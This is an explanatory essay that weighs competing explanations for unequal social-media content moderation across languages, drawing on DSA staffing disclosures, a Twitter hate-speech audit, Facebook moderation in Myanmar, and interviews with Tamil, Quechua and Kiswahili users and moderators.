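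A large language model can read the written rule every time it judges a post, so a company can change the rule by editing the text instead of paying people to label thousands of new examples. Willner has a commercial interest in this approach as a co-founder of Zentropi, which develops such software. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) reports that Zentropi's model, CoPE, matches OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at labelling posts and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Willner took about an hour to build a filter for requests to undress real people, using the company's software. *CoPE* (2025), the technical paper on the model, lists high costs, slow responses and bias among the reasons not to use ordinary language models for this work.

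Cheaper moderation could help neglected languages. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) predicted that language models could "revolutionize the economics of content moderation". If a company can apply a rule cheaply in every language, it has less financial reason to ignore Tamil or Kiswahili. Willner concludes that platforms which still allow the undressing requests have decided not to solve the problem, and the same could become true of platforms that neglect some languages.

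But human inconsistency can't by itself explain why moderation is *unequal*, since people are bad at classification in English too. A model also has to interpret the Casablanca student's caption before it can apply any rule, and Willner concedes that performance across languages "remains difficult to test and confirm".

Applying a bad policy more accurately also doesn't fix it. EFF objected to Meta's indiscriminate automated removal of the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", whose meaning depends on context. If the written policy treats the word as praise for terrorists, a model that follows the policy perfectly will keep deleting it.

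### More removal where violence is likely

Other critics worry mainly about what platforms leave up. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, opposes Meta's May 2026 decision to cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the teams that deal with abuse. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes how anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook before and during the 2018 riots in Sri Lanka, which reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. A consultancy that Meta hired found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala. In India in 2024, investigators submitted 22 advertisements in English and four Indian languages that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes.

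Where a rumour may start a riot within hours, platforms have good reason to accept more wrongful removals than they would in calmer places, because they can restore a deleted post but can't undo a killing. However, a weak classifier can wrongly remove many posts, and during a conflict some of them could be warnings or evidence of attacks.

APC and York both want more people who know the local languages, but they would probably disagree about what to do until those people are in place. The Santa Clara Principles would bar platforms from using an unreliable system to remove posts, while most of APC's examples are of people harmed because a platform did too little.

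APC also cites a case that better language skills would not have solved. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Meta, then called Facebook, had been reluctant to enforce its hate speech rules against politicians from India's ruling party. Critics accused it of protecting its business in its largest market. In 2022 more than 20 groups, including APC, asked Meta to release its full human rights assessment for India. York and McSherry now recommend this kind of disclosure for every company.

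### Colonial history and models built for English

In *Think Outside the Data*, an interview study of specialists in four low-resource languages, Farhana Shahid, Mona Elswah and Aditya Vashistha argue that the shortage of data is partly a legacy of colonial rule, which suppressed non-Western languages. Companies make the shortage worse by investing little in low-revenue markets.

More data would not be enough, in their view, because developers designed the standard methods around English. Those methods cope badly with mixed languages and with languages that build long words out of many parts, such as Quechua, which packs into one word what English spreads over several. A company could pay for many more Quechua posts and still get poor results with the same software. The authors therefore want stronger local research, wider access to data and methods designed for the languages themselves.

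This account explains why a language with 10 million speakers has so little written text to begin with, which budgets alone don't explain. It is less useful for explaining why Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew in 2021, or how it launched a Hebrew one by the following year. The argument also overlaps with York's more than it competes with it. Shahid and colleagues, like York, object to American or Western judgments about what is offensive, and the remedies they propose would also cost money.

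### The cruxes

If underinvestment is the main cause of moderation mistakes in a language, they should fall when a company hires speakers of that language and pays for good labels. If the technology is the main obstacle, moderation in Quechua should still lag far behind English even when it is well funded. If Willner is right about human limits, reviewers should disagree often even when they are fluent and well paid.

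A newer AI model can improve in every language without narrowing the gap between them. Meta expects its systems to handle slang and cultural nuance in far more languages than before, while York and McSherry are undecided about whether newer AI will close the gap. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the same model's precision and recall in many languages, on posts that native speakers wrote, and compare its results with those of reviewers who know the dialect.

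Better data and better reviewers reduce both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful posts, so platforms do not always have to accept more of one error to get less of the other. But a platform that has made all the improvements it can must still choose a threshold for removal. York's examples of lost documentation support a high threshold, at least for rules against terrorism, while APC's examples support a low one for incitement in places where violence is likely.

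The last disagreement is over whether companies should do all this out of duty or because the law requires it. The Santa Clara Principles were not designed as a template for regulation, and York and McSherry distrust laws that push platforms towards automation. But their objections don't rule out laws that require disclosure, audits or appeals. In 2020 they pointed out that EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made only by software. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and makes large platforms report how many moderators they have for each of the EU's official languages, which do not include Arabic, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua.

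## What the evidence shows about languages, staff and accuracy

The Digital Services Act has made it possible to compare how many people moderate each language. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Manuel Tonneau and colleagues took the number of moderators that companies reported for each language and divided it by the volume of posts in that language. On X, formerly Twitter, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish had 7%, according to The Media Leader. On YouTube, the same three languages averaged 55% as many moderators per post as English, but most EU languages had more than English.

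A rough calculation suggests that X's moderators were also spread unevenly relative to the languages people posted in. In its October 2023 report, X counted 2,294 moderators, and Daily Dot noted that fewer than 10% of them mainly spoke a language other than English. There were 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian. In the day of tweets that the researchers used to estimate volume, 27.6% of posts were in English, 6.7% in Spanish and 0.7% in German. X therefore had about 75 moderators for each percentage point of tweets in English, 116 in German and 3 in Spanish.

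The neglect extends into Europe. Tonneau and colleagues estimate in *Language Disparities* that about 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, despite having 78 times as many posts. If X had assigned moderators by advertising revenue alone, Italian would surely have had more. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found large disparities between languages in the DSA figures.

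These ratios are rougher than they look. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the law requires companies to report only on moderators for their service in the EU. The estimates of volume, however, cover posts worldwide. If a company counted only those moderators, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese could look worse than they are, because most of their speakers live outside the EU. English-speaking moderators may also handle nudity, spam or translated posts from anywhere. Still, only a very large correction would close a gap between 7% and 100%, so the X figures suggest that at least one company underinvested in Arabic.

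### Missing error rates

Moderator head counts can't show whether Arabic speakers suffer more mistakes. The DSA should help here too, because it now requires large platforms to report accuracy measures for their automated moderation by language. But only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X did so, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). YouTube reported near-zero recall for users' posts and near-perfect recall for advertisements. The gap suggests that the two figures don't measure the same thing.

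The EU also runs a public database in which platforms explain each removal or restriction, but they are not required to name the post's language. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that about half the records included a language, and all of those came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. The research programme AlgoSoc examined eight very large platforms, and none of them named the language. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million of these records, lists the lack of language data among the database's limitations.

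### One day on Twitter

Outsiders therefore have to measure moderation themselves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) started from every public tweet posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. The team drew 540,000 tweets in total, with samples for eight languages and for four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own hate speech policy. In February 2023 the team checked which tweets were still up.

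Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 20.4% were no longer online. Even that figure overstates how many Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's doing, removed 8.6%.

The table gives the results by language and two measures of how hard the tweets were to judge. Kappa shows how well the annotators agreed when sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Average precision shows how well the best available classifier ranked hateful tweets above the rest (1 is perfect).

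| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Gone after five months | Annotators' agreement (kappa) | Best classifier (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 26% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
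| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Tonneau and colleagues report that removal was unrelated to language, which seems to count against York's argument. But their sample had so few hateful tweets that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 percentage points. One version of the test, which also took account of scams and adult content, showed differences across the languages taken together (p = 0.03), though no single language differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Twitter may have moderated hate equally badly in Arabic and English, or there may have been a gap of, say, ten points that the sample was too small to show.

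The result that does hold up is that Twitter left most hate online in every language, including about three-quarters of it in English. Ambiguity doesn't explain this well, because tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to come down than tweets that only one did. Twitter could also act when it wanted to, since scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. So a lack of staff who speak Arabic or Spanish can't be the main reason Twitter failed to remove hate, even if it made the problem worse in those languages.

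The audit is much weaker on over-enforcement, since nobody checked whether the removals of harmless tweets were mistakes. Twitter had suspended 27% of the Arabic accounts whose sampled tweet was not hateful, but only 12% of those whose tweet was hateful. In English the shares were 11% and 12%. If Twitter was suspending ordinary Arabic speakers in such numbers, that would support a far stronger case than York has made. Spam is a likelier explanation for much of it. Across the eight languages, the typical suspended account with a neutral tweet was under four months old and had 21 followers, and on average nearly a quarter of such an account's other tweets were scams. Either way, the 22% removal rate for Arabic hate partly reflects a high rate of suspension in general, so it is poor evidence that Twitter was good at finding hate in Arabic.

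Evidence from Germany suggests that staff or laws may not be enough to get hate speech removed. X later reported more moderators per tweet in German than in English, and in 2022 a German law, NetzDG, required platforms to remove illegal hate speech. Yet hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than others. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this was because the authorities had fined companies for faulty reporting and procedures rather than for leaving hate speech up. The comparison is loose because the staffing figures come from a year after the tweets, and Elon Musk bought the company in between. The researchers attribute most of what they observed to the management before him.

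### Where software does worst

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when tweets are ranked from highest to lowest score. A random order would score about 0.003, so even Arabic's 0.08 is far better than chance. The measure rises when hate is more common, which raises French's score. But German scored higher than Arabic with almost the same number of hateful tweets, and Turkish came last by a wide margin despite having more hate than any language except French.

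The three non-European languages did worst, as York would expect. But Portuguese did better than English with less hate in the sample and, presumably, less training data, so having the most data evidently doesn't guarantee the best results.

Human disagreement doesn't seem to explain the gaps either. The Turkish annotators agreed with one another more than any other group did, yet the software did worst in Turkish. The Spanish annotators agreed least, and the software did second best in Spanish. The poor results in Turkish therefore seem to come from the software or its training data. This fits the argument in *Think Outside the Data* about languages that build long words from many parts, as Turkish does, though one language is weak evidence.

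Willner's point about human limits holds up better as an account of moderation in general. The annotators were trained native speakers who didn't have to rush through a thousand posts a day, and their overall agreement was still only 0.50. Local knowledge may help, though. Agreement was 0.42 in the English sample, which was drawn from all over the world. In the four single-country samples, with annotators chosen for each, it ranged from 0.50 in Kenya to 0.64 in the United States. York has long argued that speaking a language is different from knowing a place, and this is some of the best evidence for her argument, although the tweets and annotators differed between samples.

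Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI large language model that newer models have since surpassed. It caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. This is weaker evidence against Willner's approach than it seems. The model was given one short prompt, with instructions to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate. The annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement, so some of the model's mistakes may come from following a broader definition. A fair test would give a current model the same detailed policy as the annotators.

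It would also need to include languages that are harder to moderate. Tonneau and colleagues chose only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, and none of the eight is Burmese, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua. They also treated Arabic as one language. So the gaps they found are probably smaller than those between English and the languages that worry York most.

### Ranking posts for people to read

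A classifier too inaccurate to delete posts on its own can still help select posts for people to review. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. At the audit's average rate, 290 of every 100,000 tweets are hateful, and the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would include about 145 of them. If the platform deleted all 3,200, 95% of the removals would be mistakes. If people reviewed them first, they would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample, and the harmless tweets would stay up.

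Attention online is very uneven, which makes the job easier. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the early engagement with hate. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a queue that ranked tweets by their hate score multiplied by log(1 + early engagement). Reviewers worked from the top, each reading 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. Three people judged every tweet, so one moderator's daily work covered about 267 tweets.

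With the staff that X reported in 2023, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. English, French and German would have benefited noticeably, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated".

The simulation is a clearer sign of unequal moderation than the removal rates, but it estimates what X could have done with its moderators, not what they did. It uses public classifiers, because X's own were not available, and assumes that hate speech made up 31% of moderators' work in every language. The result for Spanish was low because X had assigned it very few moderators, even though it had one of the better classifiers.

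Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets across all eight languages would have taken 21,665 moderator positions, with wages of about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would have cost 1.3% of revenue, and German $21 million. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three would have reduced the total to 2.6% of revenue, but one person's misreading could then have removed a legitimate post. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that nobody engaged with, would have cost 16.6% of revenue.

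Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". That seems right for English and German. It is less clear for Arabic, because weak software makes each hateful tweet more expensive to find. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. But Arabic speakers posted over nine times as many tweets, so volume could account for much of the difference. Money and technology are harder to separate than the rival arguments imply, because a company can make up for a poor classifier by hiring more moderators.

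The authors argue that regulation makes this spending rational, because the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover and the DSA up to 6%. For English, French and German, moderation would cost far less than the maximum fine. But Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total cost, and the authors place both outside EU and UK jurisdiction. A company that spends only to avoid fines would have little reason to improve moderation in those two languages.

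### Myanmar since the coup

Facebook once had two Burmese-speaking reviewers and has had years to improve since then. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers for Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) collected 232 Facebook posts that they judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month, reported those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

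| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 132 | 100 |
| After reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

A chart in the study gives 140 deletions in total after the reports, but its other figures imply 135.

Within a month, 57% of the posts were gone, which suggests that Facebook no longer misses nearly all harmful posts in Burmese. But users may have deleted some themselves, so it's uncertain how many Facebook removed. The sample also excludes posts that Facebook removed immediately and the most dangerous posts, which the researchers reported at once. Without a matching sample in English, the test can't show whether Burmese speakers get worse moderation than Americans.

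Facebook accepted 3% of the user reports and 15% of the appeals that Human Rights Myanmar examined. Most of the rejected reports came back after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most of the rejected appeals after exactly 156. Human Rights Myanmar says Facebook may have closed them automatically when a deadline passed, though it can't rule out batch processing or another routine. If nobody read the reports, reviewers with better Burmese would have made no difference. Facebook would first have needed enough people or computing power to look at them.

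Local knowledge would still matter for the posts that reviewers do read. Only about 1% of posts explicitly incited imminent violence. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or terrorists, often in the same post. Reviewers can't recognise many of these slurs and accusations unless they know the stories people tell about the Rohingya.

In January 2025, Meta decided to rely less on automated removal. Human Rights Myanmar notes that Facebook's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so the drop doesn't measure how much forbidden content it now misses. Facebook publishes no separate figures for Myanmar.

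### What users and moderators report

The Center for Democracy & Technology's study relies on what users and moderators say about moderation in four low-resource languages. York advised on it, so it isn't fully independent of York's argument. Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries in 2024 and 2025, and 41% said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. The share was 58% for Tamil users, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili.

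These figures aren't error rates, because some of the posts presumably broke the rules, and many Kiswahili users said that theirs had. There was no English-speaking comparison group, and the samples were small. The Tamil figure comes from 147 people in India and Sri Lanka, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*.

Tamil and Kiswahili both lack training data, yet Tamil users reported removals more than twice as often. Two-thirds of Tamil users thought such restrictions were meant to silence them. Elswah and colleagues point to governments' growing legal power to demand removals and to a history of political conflict over the language. If they are right, some of the Tamil removals that look like a language problem result from political pressure, which better classifiers would not relieve.

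In Quechua, a shortage of expertise often leads to too little moderation. Users said that companies left much Quechua content unmoderated, and some posted in Quechua because they expected nobody to check it. One major company had brought in indigenous-language moderators only a few years earlier. A representative of one company said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Quechua speakers also described racist harassment for using their language, so the lack of moderation hurts them as well as giving them room to speak.

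The interviews show how companies can employ speakers of a language and still get poor decisions. Moderators of Tamil content sometimes received English machine translations with no indication of the original language. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, partly because outsourcing firms wanted to avoid dealing with visas. New moderators usually got two weeks of training, with examples mostly from the West, and took a dialect test that they described as easy. They then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Researchers building Kiswahili datasets often had only students or AI tools to label the examples.

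Adapting the rules to each place creates its own problems. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post videos about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Moderators told the researchers that they often forgot which rule applied where. Local rules can also protect local prejudices, for example by suppressing posts about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, comes closest to what York wants from reviewers. It relies mainly on people rather than software and assigns moderators posts from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. But it has only three million users, and it adapts its policies to each country's laws and norms, which would worry York wherever those laws restrict speech.
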